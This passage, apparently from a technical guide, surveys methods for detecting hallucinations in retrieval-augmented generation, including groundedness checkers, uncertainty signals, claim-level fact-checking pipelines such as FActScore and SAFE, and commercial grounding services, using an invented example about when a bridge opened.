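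| Relevance of the passages | The retriever's score for how well each passage matches the question | 0.84, 0.82 and 0.81 |
| Agreement among the passages | The share of pairs that give the same answer | 1 of 3 pairs |
| Stability of the answer | The share of repeated runs that still give the same answer after a change to the passages | 2 of 3 runs |
| Support for each sentence | A checker's score for each pair of passage and sentence | Two passages support 1913 and one contradicts it |

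Relevance scores are weak evidence of correctness. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that a relevant passage may contain the answer or merely concern the same topic. Here all three passages match the question well but disagree about the year. Comparing them reveals the conflict but doesn't show which year is right.

To measure stability, the system can leave out one passage at a time and ask the question again. In the example, the answer changes to 1931 when the tourist website is missing, perhaps because the local history then comes first in the prompt. Reordering the passages tests this directly, since the evidence is the same in any order. The developer can also change the year to 1923 in the passages from both websites. If the model still answers 1913, it isn't relying on them.

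A finer version of this test uses probabilities and needs no new answers. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, has a model score the same answer with and without the passages:

gap = average over the sentence's tokens of [ln p(with passages) − ln p(without passages)]

If the model gives a sentence nearly the same probability with and without the retrieved passages, this suggests that the sentence doesn't depend on them, so the system flags it. The system can also remove each passage in turn and show a reviewer the one whose removal lowers the sentence's probability most.

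Suppose the token "1913" has a probability of 0.8 with all three passages, 0.7 without the blog and 0.3 without any passages. Removing all the passages lowers the token's natural log probability by 0.98, but removing only the blog lowers it by 0.13, because the tourist website still supplies the year. Bouke warns that such redundancy weakens the signal, and so does prior knowledge. If the model already gave "1913" a probability of 0.95 without any passages, adding them could not raise the log probability by more than about 0.05, however clearly they supported the date.

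### Passages that copy one source

Two passages giving 1913 and one giving 1931 seems to be good evidence for 1913. Suppose each source independently has the right year with probability 0.8. Suppose also that 1913 and 1931 are the only candidates and are equally likely at the start. The probability of seeing these dates is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 if 1913 is right and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 if 1931 is right. The probability of 1913 is therefore 0.128 / (0.128 + 0.032) = 80%.

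If the blog copied its date from the tourist website, it adds no evidence. That leaves one independent source for each year, so the probability of 1913 falls to 50%. Ten more copies would not change that probability, but would raise the measured agreement among the passages.

Online sources often copy from one another. A travel writer who needs a date will usually look it up online instead of visiting an archive, and many sites republish the same press release or encyclopedia entry. Retrieval can make the problem worse because passages with nearly the same wording get nearly the same relevance score, so several copies may fill the top results and push out an independent source.

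A developer can remove passages that have almost identical wording or link to the same source, but this misses passages whose writer copied a date and reworded the sentence. One source with its own access to the fact, such as a newspaper from the day of the event, is stronger evidence than several more websites whose sources are unknown.

### Whether the passages are sufficient

A system can also check whether the passages contain enough information to answer the question. Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if the question has a plausible answer given the information in the passages, and insufficient if that information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. This check doesn't require the model's answer or the correct one.

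The tourist website and the blog alone are sufficient context for the bridge question, even if their date is wrong. Adding the local history makes the context insufficient because the passages then contradict each other. If the passages made clear that trains began to cross in 1913 and cars in 1931, the context would be sufficient again, since it would answer either reading of the question.

For a study by Joren and colleagues, people labelled whether the context was sufficient to answer the question in 115 deliberately difficult cases. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one example, matched 93% of the labels, with a margin of error of about 5 points. An entailment model matched 83%, even though it also received the correct answers. For some experiments, the researchers used a checker that needs less computation. It reads long contexts in pieces of 1,600 tokens and accepts the whole context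 if any piece is sufficient. It can therefore miss contradictions between pieces. If one piece gives the year as 1913 and another gives it as 1931, each would pass.

The leading models of 2024 answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly even when the retrieved passages didn't contain enough information to answer them. Sometimes the model had learned the answer in training, sometimes the passages filled a gap in what it had learned, and on yes-or-no questions it could guess. Withholding every answer with insufficient context would discard these correct answers too. Combining a label for whether the context was sufficient with the model's stated confidence worked better, raising the share of correct answers among those given by up to 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. For Gemma 27B on one set of multi-step questions, however, adding the label was no better than using stated confidence alone.

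Documents also made the models less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 19%. Some of this change is desirable, because the documents often supply the answer. But all the models gave many false answers when the documents didn't contain enough information.

### Why uncertainty scores mislead once documents are added

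Uncertainty scores can fall for the same reason, whether or not the documents help. In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) asked two small models questions from PopQA, which covers less famous subjects. They sampled ten answers to each question and compared the average scores when the models were given no document, an irrelevant document or a document containing the answer.

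| Model | Signal | No document | Irrelevant document | Document with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Degree score | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Llama 2 7B | Eigenvalue score | 4.25 | 2.28 | 1.17 |
| Mistral 7B | Degree score | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | Eigenvalue score | 4.18 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

For Mistral, adding an irrelevant document reduced the eigenvalue score, which estimates the number of distinct meanings, from about four to about one. The right document reduced it just as much, but irrelevant documents did not improve accuracy. An uncertainty threshold chosen without documents would therefore accept almost every answer once a document was added.

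When an irrelevant document left Llama 2's answer unchanged, the average degree score rose slightly, from 0.26 to 0.31, so the overall fall must come from questions on which the answer changed. On those questions, the model may have repeated a wrong name from the document. It may also have replied each time that the document didn't contain the answer, which is reasonable but counts as an error under exact matching.

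Soudani and colleagues propose five rules for how a model's uncertainty should change when a developer gives it retrieved documents. Uncertainty should fall if the documents support the model's original answer or lead the model to replace a wrong answer with a right one. It should rise if the model keeps an answer that the documents contradict or replaces a right answer with a wrong one. It should barely change if the documents are irrelevant and the answer stays the same.

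None of the seven signals tested followed all five rules. With passages from an ordinary retriever, Llama 2's average degree score should have risen on questions where the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one, but it fell from 0.32 to 0.12.

Their correction multiplies the uncertainty score by a factor that depends on support from the documents:

factor = 1.20 − 0.05 × (same answer with and without documents) − 0.05 × (support for the answer without documents) − 0.90 × (support for the answer with documents)

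Each term in brackets is a score between 0 and 1 from an entailment model or a groundedness checker. Because of the 0.90 weight, most of the correction comes from checking the answer against the documents. Suppose the only retrieved passage says 1913. If the passage changes the model's answer from 1931 to 1913, the factor is 0.30, which lowers an uncertainty of 0.90 to 0.27. If the model still answers 1931, the factor is 1.15, which raises the uncertainty to about 1.04. For Llama 2, the correction raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.67 to 0.76 on a set of real Google queries, from 0.73 to 0.80 on trivia and from 0.64 to 0.72 on PopQA.

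Longer answers are even harder to assess. Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 signals on RAGTruth, and most had an AUROC near or below 0.5, the value expected from guessing. Averaged over the three models, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.42 and perplexity 0.44. The signal based on attention weights reached 0.69, the same as counting tokens.

An AUROC below 0.5 means that hallucinated answers tended to look more certain than the others. This may partly result from mixing RAGTruth's three tasks, if the models made more errors on a task that also produced less varied answers. Oblovatny and colleagues tested questions and summaries separately, and their results fit this explanation. For Mistral-7B and Llama 2 7B, semantic entropy scored 0.51 to 0.54 on these tasks, compared with 0.70 and 0.73 on short questions about Wikipedia passages. Even without mixing tasks, semantic entropy would have been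 almost useless on RAGTruth.

### How groundedness checkers work

A groundedness checker reads the passages and the answer together, so it can detect an unsupported sentence that the model wrote with complete certainty. Many checkers work sentence by sentence:

1. Split the answer into sentences or smaller claims.
2. Where a sentence depends on its neighbours, rewrite it to stand alone. "It opened in 1913" becomes "The bridge opened in 1913".
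3. Score each sentence against each passage.
4. Keep the highest score for each sentence, on the assumption that one supporting passage is enough.
5. Flag every sentence that scores below a threshold. (Conformal filtering is one way to choose the threshold.)

Keeping only the highest support score hides conflicts between passages. Both "It opened in 1913" and "It opened in 1931" pass, because at least one of the three passages about the bridge supports each year. To detect such conflicts, a developer must also keep the contradiction scores.

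The simplest checker is an entailment classifier with the passage as premise and the answer sentence as hypothesis. Such classifiers often fail when the support is spread over several sentences of the passage. For example, one sentence might say that work on a bridge began in 1909, and another that the bridge opened four years after work began. The classifier has to combine the two to confirm that the bridge opened in 1913.

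*MiniCheck* (2024) trains small models to check claims against documents. In one method of creating training data, GPT-3.5 breaks a claim into individual facts, and GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact that support it only in combination. GPT-4 then writes a document containing all of these sentences, which supports the claim, and further versions that each leave one sentence out, which usually don't support it. A second method removes sentences from real documents. Together, the two methods produced 14,000 training examples, and the best model also trained on 21,000 difficult examples of ordinary entailment.

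The test data combined ten collections of claims labelled by people, about 13,000 in all. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims correctly accepted and the share of unsupported claims correctly flagged. Guessing scores 50% on this measure.

| Checker | Parameters | Balanced accuracy | Cost of checking all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 trained only on entailment data | 770 million | 61.4% | $0.24 |
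| AlignScore, an earlier checker | 355 million | 70.4% | $0.20 |
| MiniCheck | 770 million | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| GPT-4 | Not public | 75.3% | $107 |

The first and third rows use the same underlying model, so the better training data accounts for the improvement. Checking each fact separately instead of whole sentences lowered MiniCheck's score by 1.4 points, barely changed GPT-4's, and cost two to four times as much. Rewriting sentences to stand alone didn't help on these data either. Both steps may still help to find documents or show a reviewer which detail is wrong.

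A checker with a balanced accuracy of 75% makes many errors. Suppose it is right about 75% of supported sentences and 75% of unsupported ones, and that 100 of 1,000 sentences are unsupported. It would flag 75 of those but also 225 supported sentences, so three out of four flags would be false alarms. If its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag at least one sentence in 94% of fully supported ten-sentence answers. A system that rejects an answer because of a single flag therefore needs a much stricter threshold for flagging a sentence.

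Vectara's HHEM (Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model) is another small classifier of this type. It takes a source text and a generated text and returns a score from 0 to 1 for how well the source supports the generated text. Because the score covers the whole generated text, a developer who wants to locate an error has to submit the answer sentence by sentence.

Span detectors mark the unsupported words directly. They read the question, passages and answer together and label each token of the answer, so in "It opened in 1931" they could mark only the year. LettuceDetect, a widely used example, was trained on RAGTruth's labels. *Beyond Document Grounding* (2026) extends the approach to computer code and the output of software tools, using a generative model with two billion parameters. The model's span-level F1, which balances false alarms against missed text, was 0.689, compared with 0.642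 for a version of LettuceDetect. On answers from coding agents, the scores were 0.602 and 0.508. These answers are harder to check because they often contain new code, and because some errors are misunderstandings of the request, which no document directly contradicts.

An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to judge whether the passages support a sentence. The system can use the probability of the reply "yes" as a score. A judge needs no special training and can generate an explanation for its decision, but it usually needs far more computation than a small classifier.

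### Results on RAGTruth and newer benchmarks

*RAGTruth* (2024) contains nearly 18,000 labelled answers. *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes RAGTruth's four types of error: evident and subtle contradictions of the document, and evident and subtle additions with no basis in it. If the document gives 1913 as the opening date, "It opened in 1931" is an evident contradiction, while "It opened to great excitement" might be a subtle addition.

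Published scores on RAGTruth are hard to compare. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes no direct comparison with earlier detectors because they use different training data, settings and measures. Results also depend on the version of the benchmark. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports that its method beat the best rival by 0.35 in F1 on one variant, RAGTruth++, but by only 0.12 on another, RAGTruth-Enhance.

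Comparisons are most useful when they test every method on the same sentences. Bouke compared methods on 4,191 sentences from 600 RAGTruth answers, with about 13% of the sentences unsupported. The probability gap had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75 with six different scoring models, none of which had written the answers. That was better than an entailment classifier and about as good as trained checkers that read one part of the document at a time. Trained checkers that read the whole document did better than the gap, as did an LLM judge with 14 billion parameters. But computing the gap with the smallest scoring model took only about a forty-seventh of the computation the judge needed.

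The gap was least useful for short answers to questions, because the scoring model could often produce the answer without the documents. Agnimo and colleagues also tested a similar signal on RAGTruth and got an AUROC of 0.33. Their version scores whole answers and removes the whole prompt, including the question, while Bouke's scores sentences and removes only the documents. Scoring sentences raised Bouke's AUROC by only 0.03 to 0.07, so it explains a small part of the difference in results. The result evidently depends on details of the method or the sample, so a developer should test the signal before relying on it.

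A method that reads the retrieved document may do only slightly better than one that doesn't when scoring whole answers. In tests by Agnimo and colleagues, AlignScore reached an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.69 for counting the answer's tokens. Length is a strong baseline for whole answers, but a reviewer can't use it to find which sentence to correct.

Errors that models make naturally are much harder to detect than errors that researchers ask them to insert. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, trained a classifier that reached an F1 of 99.6% on HaluEval, where a model was told to write false answers. On natural errors in RAGTruth and in their own benchmark, TRIVIA+, the same kind of classifier reached only 66% to 69%. Flagging every answer in TRIVIA+ would give an F1 of about 52%, because 35% of the answers contain an error.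 Prompting a language model to act as judge was competitive with more specialised methods.

TRIVIA+ has longer documents than earlier benchmarks, averaging 9,300 characters and reaching 94,000. Chen and colleagues selected questions on which a large model's answer shared few words with the reference answer in order to find more errors, so the error rate in TRIVIA+ doesn't represent ordinary use. Neither TRIVIA+ nor RAGTruth covers current models. *LUMINA* (2025) lists the sources of RAGTruth's answers as Llama 2, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the newest model in TRIVIA+ dates from 2024. Stronger models probably make fewer and subtler errors, which would make flags less reliable, but stronger models should also be better at judging answers.

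### Supported answers and true answers

Suppose the bridge opened in 1931, but the retriever returns only the tourist website and the blog. The passages are relevant, agree with each other and are sufficient to answer the question. The false answer "It opened in 1913" stays the same when the system removes either passage, and a groundedness checker rates it as fully supported. If the model instead answers 1931 from its training data, the checker will flag the true answer as unsupported.

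Whether that flag is a mistake depends on the task. If the user asked for a summary of the tourist website, 1931 is an error. RAGTruth also labels unsupported statements as hallucinations even when they are true. If the user asked when the bridge opened, they want the real date, and a groundedness score is then only as reliable as the documents.

Soudani and colleagues explicitly assume that the documents are accurate and don't contradict one another. When the documents are wrong, their correction lowers the uncertainty of the false answer and raises that of the true one. A developer should therefore store the groundedness score separately from any estimate that the answer is true. If the passages also include the local history, the system can report the conflict by answering, "Two websites give 1913, but a local history gives 1931." The passages support that answer, and it is accurate whichever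 year is right.

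## Running a fact-checking backend

Unlike a groundedness checker, a fact-checking backend searches for new evidence after the model has answered, so it can catch an error that the model repeats in every sample or copies from a retrieved page. It is also much slower, and each of its steps can introduce errors.

### One answer, step by step

Suppose the bridge in the invented example is called Aldermoor Bridge, and a model writes two sentences about it: "It opened in 1931, and Ellen Marsh designed it. It was the county's first steel bridge and is still its most beautiful."

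The system splits this answer into four claims: the opening date, the designer, the first steel bridge and the most beautiful one. It rewrites each claim to stand alone, so "It opened in 1931" becomes "Aldermoor Bridge opened in 1931". It then drops the claim about beauty because it is an opinion.

Next, it writes a search query for each remaining claim. "Aldermoor Bridge opening date" is a safer query than "Aldermoor Bridge opened 1931", which would favour pages that contain that year, including any that repeat the error. Finally, a language model or an entailment model compares each claim with the search results and gives a verdict.

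| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Aldermoor Bridge opened in 1931 | A newspaper report of the opening ceremony, dated May 1913 | Contradicted |
| Ellen Marsh designed Aldermoor Bridge | Signed drawings in the county archive's online catalogue | Supported |
| Aldermoor Bridge was the county's first steel bridge | Pages about the bridge, none of which compares it with others | Not found |

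One way to combine the verdicts is to take the share of supported claims, which here is one in three. A stricter rule rates the whole answer as contradicted if any claim is contradicted, supported if every claim is supported, and "not found" otherwise. Keeping the verdicts separate is more useful for repairing the answer, because the system can correct the date, keep the designer and mark the third claim as unconfirmed.

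### FActScore and SAFE

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known early version of this procedure in *FActScore*. They had three commercial systems write biographies of 183 people and paid freelancers to check every fact against Wikipedia. They chose single facts rather than sentences as the unit because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. A biography contained 26 to 41 facts on average and cost $4 to check. When two people checked the same biography, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels. The freelancers found support for 42.5% of the facts from InstructGPT, 58.3% from ChatGPT and 71.5% from the search-based system Perplexity.

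In the automatic version, one model splits the text into facts, a retriever finds Wikipedia passages, and another model judges each fact. The best variant for each system came within two percentage points of the human score. However, an average can be accurate even when the individual verdicts are not. Random verdicts would give a score of 50%, which is 7.5 points from InstructGPT's true score. The automatic score is therefore useful for ranking models but is weak evidence that any one flag is right.

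SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia. It rewrites each fact to stand alone, drops facts that are irrelevant to the question, and runs five searches by default for each remaining fact.

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared both systems with their own, BAFE, which checks Wikipedia first and runs a single Google search only for facts that Wikipedia doesn't support. Three people with full internet access labelled 786 facts from biographies, and the majority label counted as correct.

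| Checker | Agreement with people | Cost per response | Time per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

SAFE's extra searches often returned duplicates, and short search snippets sometimes caused errors because they lacked context. The 28.7 minutes is the time without parallel processing, so a product could run SAFE faster.

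Simple agreement with human labels makes a checker look good when most facts are true. In the same study, BAFE rated 90% to 95% of the facts in GPT-4o's biographies as supported. If a similar share of the 786 test facts were supported, a checker that accepted everything would have matched the human labels about as often as BAFE did.

### Checking fewer claims, faster

FActScore and SAFE treat every claim as checkable, but most long answers also contain advice, opinions and hypotheticals. VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) therefore extracts only claims that describe a single event or state and that a reliable source could confirm.

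Fact-checking a response is still slow. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a typical 14-sentence response yields 23 claims. Checking the response takes 14 model calls to extract the claims, 23 searches and 23 model calls to judge them, about 100 seconds in all. The paper's own system searches once per sentence, then uses a small trained model to extract and judge all the claims in one pass. It takes about 15 seconds per response, which is 6.6 times as fast.

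The faster system gives models nearly the same relative scores as VeriScore (correlation 0.94), but it agrees with VeriScore less on individual claims. It missed 15% of the claims VeriScore extracted and gave a different verdict on about a fifth of the claims both systems extracted. A developer could use it to compare models, though using it to correct a particular answer is riskier.

Both systems combine their verdicts into an F1 score, so that a model can't score well just by saying very little. Rajendhran and colleagues take the harmonic mean of two ratios. The first is the share of claims that are supported, and the second is the number of checkable claims divided by the number in the median response, capped at 1. The bridge answer has three checkable claims, one of them supported. If the median response had six, the score would be the harmonic mean of 0.33 and 0.5, which is 0.40. *Only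 Say What You Know* (2026) still uses this kind of score, with VeriScore, run on GPT-5, as its main measure.

Newer systems do not always judge each claim separately. *FactReasoner* (2025) represents the logical relations between claims and pieces of evidence as a graph, and uses the whole graph to calculate how likely each claim is to be true. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) keeps most sentences whole. It maps the facts that connect names and other entities in a sentence, and judges the sentence in parts only if this map falls into separate pieces or contains a long chain of connections. It then searches again for evidence on any part that remains uncertain.

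### How accurate the checkers are

Wang and colleagues tested several systems on long answers on general and scientific subjects, using labels based on human judgements. The table shows results with GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model. Balanced accuracy is averaged over three datasets, and guessing would score 50%. The other columns are averages per response on the largest dataset, where a response has about 31 sentences.

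| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Claims or sentences checked | Model calls | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 53.5% | 94 | 125 | 94 |
| VeriScore | 64.5% | 34 | 45 | 34 |
| FastFact | 59.1% | 17 | 23 | 5 |
| ElementCheck | 64.8% | 18 | 26 | 21 |

SAFE's result looks much worse than its 84% agreement with people, but the two tests differ. The lower result is a balanced accuracy, which doesn't reward a system for accepting everything. That test also appears to have used one search per claim instead of SAFE's usual five. It counted a sentence as unsupported if any of its claims failed, which penalizes systems that split sentences into many claims, because each extra claim is another chance of a false alarm.

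The systems also gave verdicts on different shares of the sentences. On 2,468 sentences that VeriScore, FastFact and ElementCheck all judged, VeriScore and ElementCheck both scored about 74% at separating supported sentences from the rest. When they also had to distinguish "contradicted" from "not found", ElementCheck had a balanced accuracy of 57% and VeriScore 52%, compared with 33% for guessing.

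Switching ElementCheck to a newer model changed the kind of errors it made more than its overall accuracy. On the largest dataset, where about 81% of the sentences were supported, ElementCheck with GPT-4o-mini caught 56% of the unsupported sentences and wrongly flagged 13% of the supported ones. With GPT-5.1, it caught 80% but wrongly flagged 33%. As a result, about half of the flags were false alarms with GPT-4o-mini, and nearly two-thirds were with GPT-5.1. The strongest models of late 2026 may do better, but replacing the model won't necessarily reduce false alarms.

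Retrieving more results per search didn't help either. In a version of ElementCheck that made one search per sentence, raising the number of results from 10 to 20 reduced the share of unsupported sentences it caught from 16% to 11%. Searching again for the uncertain parts, with 10 results each time, raised that share to 52%.

Some apparent errors may be errors in the labels. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found that ambiguous and wrong labels can significantly change how fact-checking models rank. A claim can be ambiguous because a word has two meanings, the document is incomplete, the verdict depends on rounding, or the reader needs outside knowledge. For example, if a source gives a bridge's length as 298 metres, people may disagree about whether it supports a claim of 300 metres.

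### Claims that lose their context

A claim can change meaning when a system removes it from its sentence. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a podcast on electric vehicles in which John Smith supported government regulations. The extracted claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a search might find that he opposes regulation of healthcare, and the system would then reject a true statement.

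A fact-checking system can also reach the right verdict using evidence about the wrong person. For example, it might extract "Miller has been described as an architect" from a sentence describing Miller as the architect of an immigration policy, then find support on a page about another man, who designs buildings.

Metropolitansky and Larson detect such problems by checking each claim twice, once as extracted and once with all its context restored. Missing context matters if the verdict changes. Their extraction system, Claimify, puts inferred context in square brackets so that a reviewer can see what it added. If it can't determine which of two readings of a sentence is correct, it extracts nothing from that sentence. This avoids checking the wrong claim but leaves the sentence unchecked, so a product should not present it as verified.

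A developer can also keep the original text available to the model throughout the process. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) describes a pipeline in which the model receives the original statement alongside its parts when it selects evidence and gives a verdict.

Even systems with carefully separated steps often use evidence about the wrong person or thing. *R2VC* (Dixit and Pandey, 2026) generates 16 candidate verdicts for each claim and uses an entailment model to choose between them. It was right on 84.7% of the claims in FEVER, a set of statements to check against Wikipedia, compared with 76.2% without that selection step. Dixit and Pandey examined 250 errors by hand and found that retrieval failures were the main cause, especially evidence about the wrong entity. An entailment model checks whether a passage fits a claim,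 so if the claim is about Aldermoor Bridge, the model can easily accept a passage about another bridge of that name in a different county.

Splitting too finely causes a different problem, because it adds trivial claims that raise the score. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that "California implemented a plastic bag ban" also implies "California exists", so there is no obvious place to stop splitting. In the bridge answer, adding "Aldermoor Bridge exists" and "Aldermoor Bridge is in the county" would raise the share of supported claims from one in three to three in five without making the answer more accurate.

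### Missing and unreliable evidence

"Not found" can mean that a claim is false, that no one has published the evidence, or that the search missed it. Zhao and colleagues describe an example of the third, in which a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty correctly named the director of *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore rejected this fact because it was on the film's Wikipedia page but not on Flaherty's.

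A claim's absence from a source is stronger evidence against the claim when the source would normally mention such a fact. Perplexity listed the 1934 film *Cleopatra* among Julia Faye's notable films, but Min and colleagues found that neither her Wikipedia page nor the film's page mentioned the other. A short page about Aldermoor Bridge is unlikely to compare it with every other bridge in the county, so an omission there doesn't similarly count against the claim that the bridge was the county's first steel one. Systems that return only "supported" and "unsupported" treat these cases alike, so they will flag many true claims about obscure subjects.

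The search may also return bad evidence. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) gives fact-checking agents written rules based on how human experts work. The rules rank sources in four levels of reliability, set criteria for when two sources are independent, and require agents to search for evidence against the claim before giving a verdict.

Text written by language models makes it harder to judge whether sources are independent. If a website used a model to write its page about the bridge, the page may contain the same wrong year as the answer, and a search will then appear to confirm the error. A source published before such models existed cannot contain errors copied from them, but no such source exists for recent events.

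A citation beside a sentence does not show that anyone has checked the sentence. In biographies generated by Perplexity, 36.0% of the supported sentences and 37.6% of the unsupported ones had citations.

### A checker that shares the model's mistake

If the checking model has learned the same false fact as the model that wrote the answer, it may accept the error. Min and colleagues had ChatGPT judge facts from biographies it had written, without giving it any documents. It rated 90% of them as true, while people found support for only 58%. When ChatGPT received Wikipedia passages, the share it rated as true fell to 65%.

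Shared mistakes probably explain only part of this gap. Without documents, ChatGPT overrated InstructGPT's biographies by even more, accepting 82% of the facts while people found support for 42.5%. The two models came from the same developer and probably had similar knowledge gaps, but ChatGPT may also have tended to accept any plausible statement.

Evidence reduces the problem only if the checker uses it. A developer can test this, as with the model that writes the answer, by changing a date in the supporting passage and seeing whether the verdict changes. As a second safeguard, the developer can have the checker quote the passage behind each verdict and have a different model judge whether the quotation supports the claim.

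### What commercial services check

Most commercial checks don't search for evidence. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* and Amazon Web Services' *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describe services that compare an answer only with text the customer supplies. Amazon Web Services' *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes a service that tests answers against logical rules extracted from a customer's document, such as a leave policy.

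The exception is a feature for individual users. An older version of Google's *Double-check responses from Gemini Apps* describes a button that searches the web for content related to statements in an existing answer.

| Service | Compares the answer with | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, check grounding | Up to 200 supplied passages | A support score from 0 to 1, citations and optional scores for each sentence |
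| Microsoft, groundedness detection | Supplied sources | Whether the answer is grounded and which text is not, with an optional explanation or correction |
| AWS, contextual grounding | A supplied source and the user's question | Separate scores for grounding and relevance |
| AWS, Automated Reasoning | Rules from the customer's document | Findings such as "valid", "invalid" or "satisfiable", with the rules behind them |
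| Google, Gemini double-check | Google Search results | Green, orange or no highlighting, with links where available |

Without a web search, these checks can be fast. Google Cloud says its service responds in under 500 milliseconds. The service treats each sentence as a single claim, so one wrong detail makes the whole sentence unsupported. In Google's example about the film *Titanic*, "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet" gets no citation, even though Winslet did star in it. The sentence giving Aldermoor Bridge's date and designer would fail in the same way, and the result would not show whether the date or the designer was wrong.

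Microsoft's optional correction feature rewrites unsupported text to match the source. This fixes misquotations, but if the source has the wrong year, the feature will replace a correct date with a false one. Microsoft says the explanations require the customer's own deployment of GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

The AWS relevance score detects answers that are accurate but don't address the question, such as "The capital of UK is London" in reply to a question about Japan. The customer sets minimum scores, and the service can block answers that score below them. In the default version, even a reasonable inference lowers the grounding score if the source doesn't state it.

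In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow the customer's rules. The guarantee does not cover the first step, in which a language model translates the answer into logic and can make mistakes. It also covers only what the rules describe. In an example from AWS, the statement "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" may count as valid if no rule addresses whether the note is genuine. The service reports its findings but does not block the answer, and AWS charges for every request, whatever the result.

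Google's double-check feature highlights a statement in green if its search found similar content. It uses orange if the search found either content that differs from the statement or nothing relevant, so the contradicted opening date and the unconfirmed claim about the first steel bridge could both be orange. A user has to click on each statement to see what the search found.

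## Combining the signals and choosing which answers to verify

A fact-checking backend can take minutes to check one answer, so few products can run it on every answer. A developer can use faster uncertainty signals to choose which answers to check. Every signal misses some errors, so it makes sense to combine several, but this helps only if they fail on different answers.

### When a second signal helps

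Suppose two signals each have an AUROC of 0.76, and a developer averages them. If both scores follow bell curves and their random errors are unrelated, the average has an AUROC of 0.84. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, its AUROC is only 0.77. At the extreme, perplexity and the geometric mean of the token probabilities always rank answers in the same order, so combining them adds no information.

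Token probabilities and agreement between samples differ more. Semantic entropy is zero when all the samples fall into one group, and Pawar and colleagues tested whether token probabilities could still identify errors in those cases. Their TopK score adds the average token entropy to the variation in confidence between samples. On six of seven datasets, its median was higher for wrong answers than for right ones. But depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of the wrong answers scored below the median right answer. If the score were unrelated to correctness, about 50% would. Adding token probabilities therefore catches some of the errors that semantic entropy misses, but many remain undetected.

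### Fixed formulas

The simplest way to combine signals is a formula that needs no training. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, multiply two measures of the displayed answer:

CoCoA = (uncertainty from token probabilities) × (average dissimilarity to the sampled answers)

In the bridge example, "It opened in 1931" has a probability of 0.41, whose negative logarithm is 0.90. Four of the ten samples give another year, so the dissimilarity is 0.40 and the score is 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36. If the system displays 1928 instead, the negative logarithm is 2.69 and the dissimilarity is 0.90, so the score is 2.42.

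Vashurin and colleagues tested the formula on question answering, translation and summarization, using three open base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Multiplying by dissimilarity gave a higher prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) than perplexity alone in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, with an average gain of 0.03 across all nine. Semantic entropy also used both token probabilities and samples in this test, but it did worse than perplexity alone in all nine. Vashurin and colleagues attribute this to semantic entropy averaging over all the samples instead of scoring the answer the user sees.

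If all ten samples repeat the displayed answer, the dissimilarity is 0, so multiplying makes the score 0 too, however low the token probabilities are. Adding the two measures would avoid this problem, but it worked less well in their tests.

*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) describes CoCoA as possibly too computationally intensive where speed is critical, but as a strong upper bound on what uncertainty signals can achieve together. Later comparisons with trained classifiers contradict the upper-bound claim.

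DiNCo combines agreement with stated confidence. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025), which introduced it, found that models more readily accept a claim when they have little information about its subject. A model might answer 1931 with a stated confidence of 0.9 and, when asked separately about 1913 and 1928, give them 0.7 and 0.2. Since only one of these years can be right, DiNCo divides 0.9 by the total of 1.8, which gives 0.5. If the agreement between samples is 0.6, DiNCo averages the two numbers for a final confidence of 0.55. It also uses an entailment model to give less weight to alternatives that repeat one another or don't contradict the answer.

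Wang and Zhang compared DiNCo with two other formulas. BSDetector adds 70% of an agreement score to 30% of the model's own verdict on its answer (correct, incorrect or not sure). SteerConf repeats the question with prompts that push the model towards caution or confidence. It then multiplies the average stated confidence by two factors, one that falls if the confidence changes between prompts and one that falls if the answer does.

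| Method | AUROC, all four models | AUROC, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| SteerConf | 0.826 | 0.795 |
| Candidates and "None of the above", five replies | 0.825 | 0.809 |
| DiNCo | 0.817 | 0.803 |
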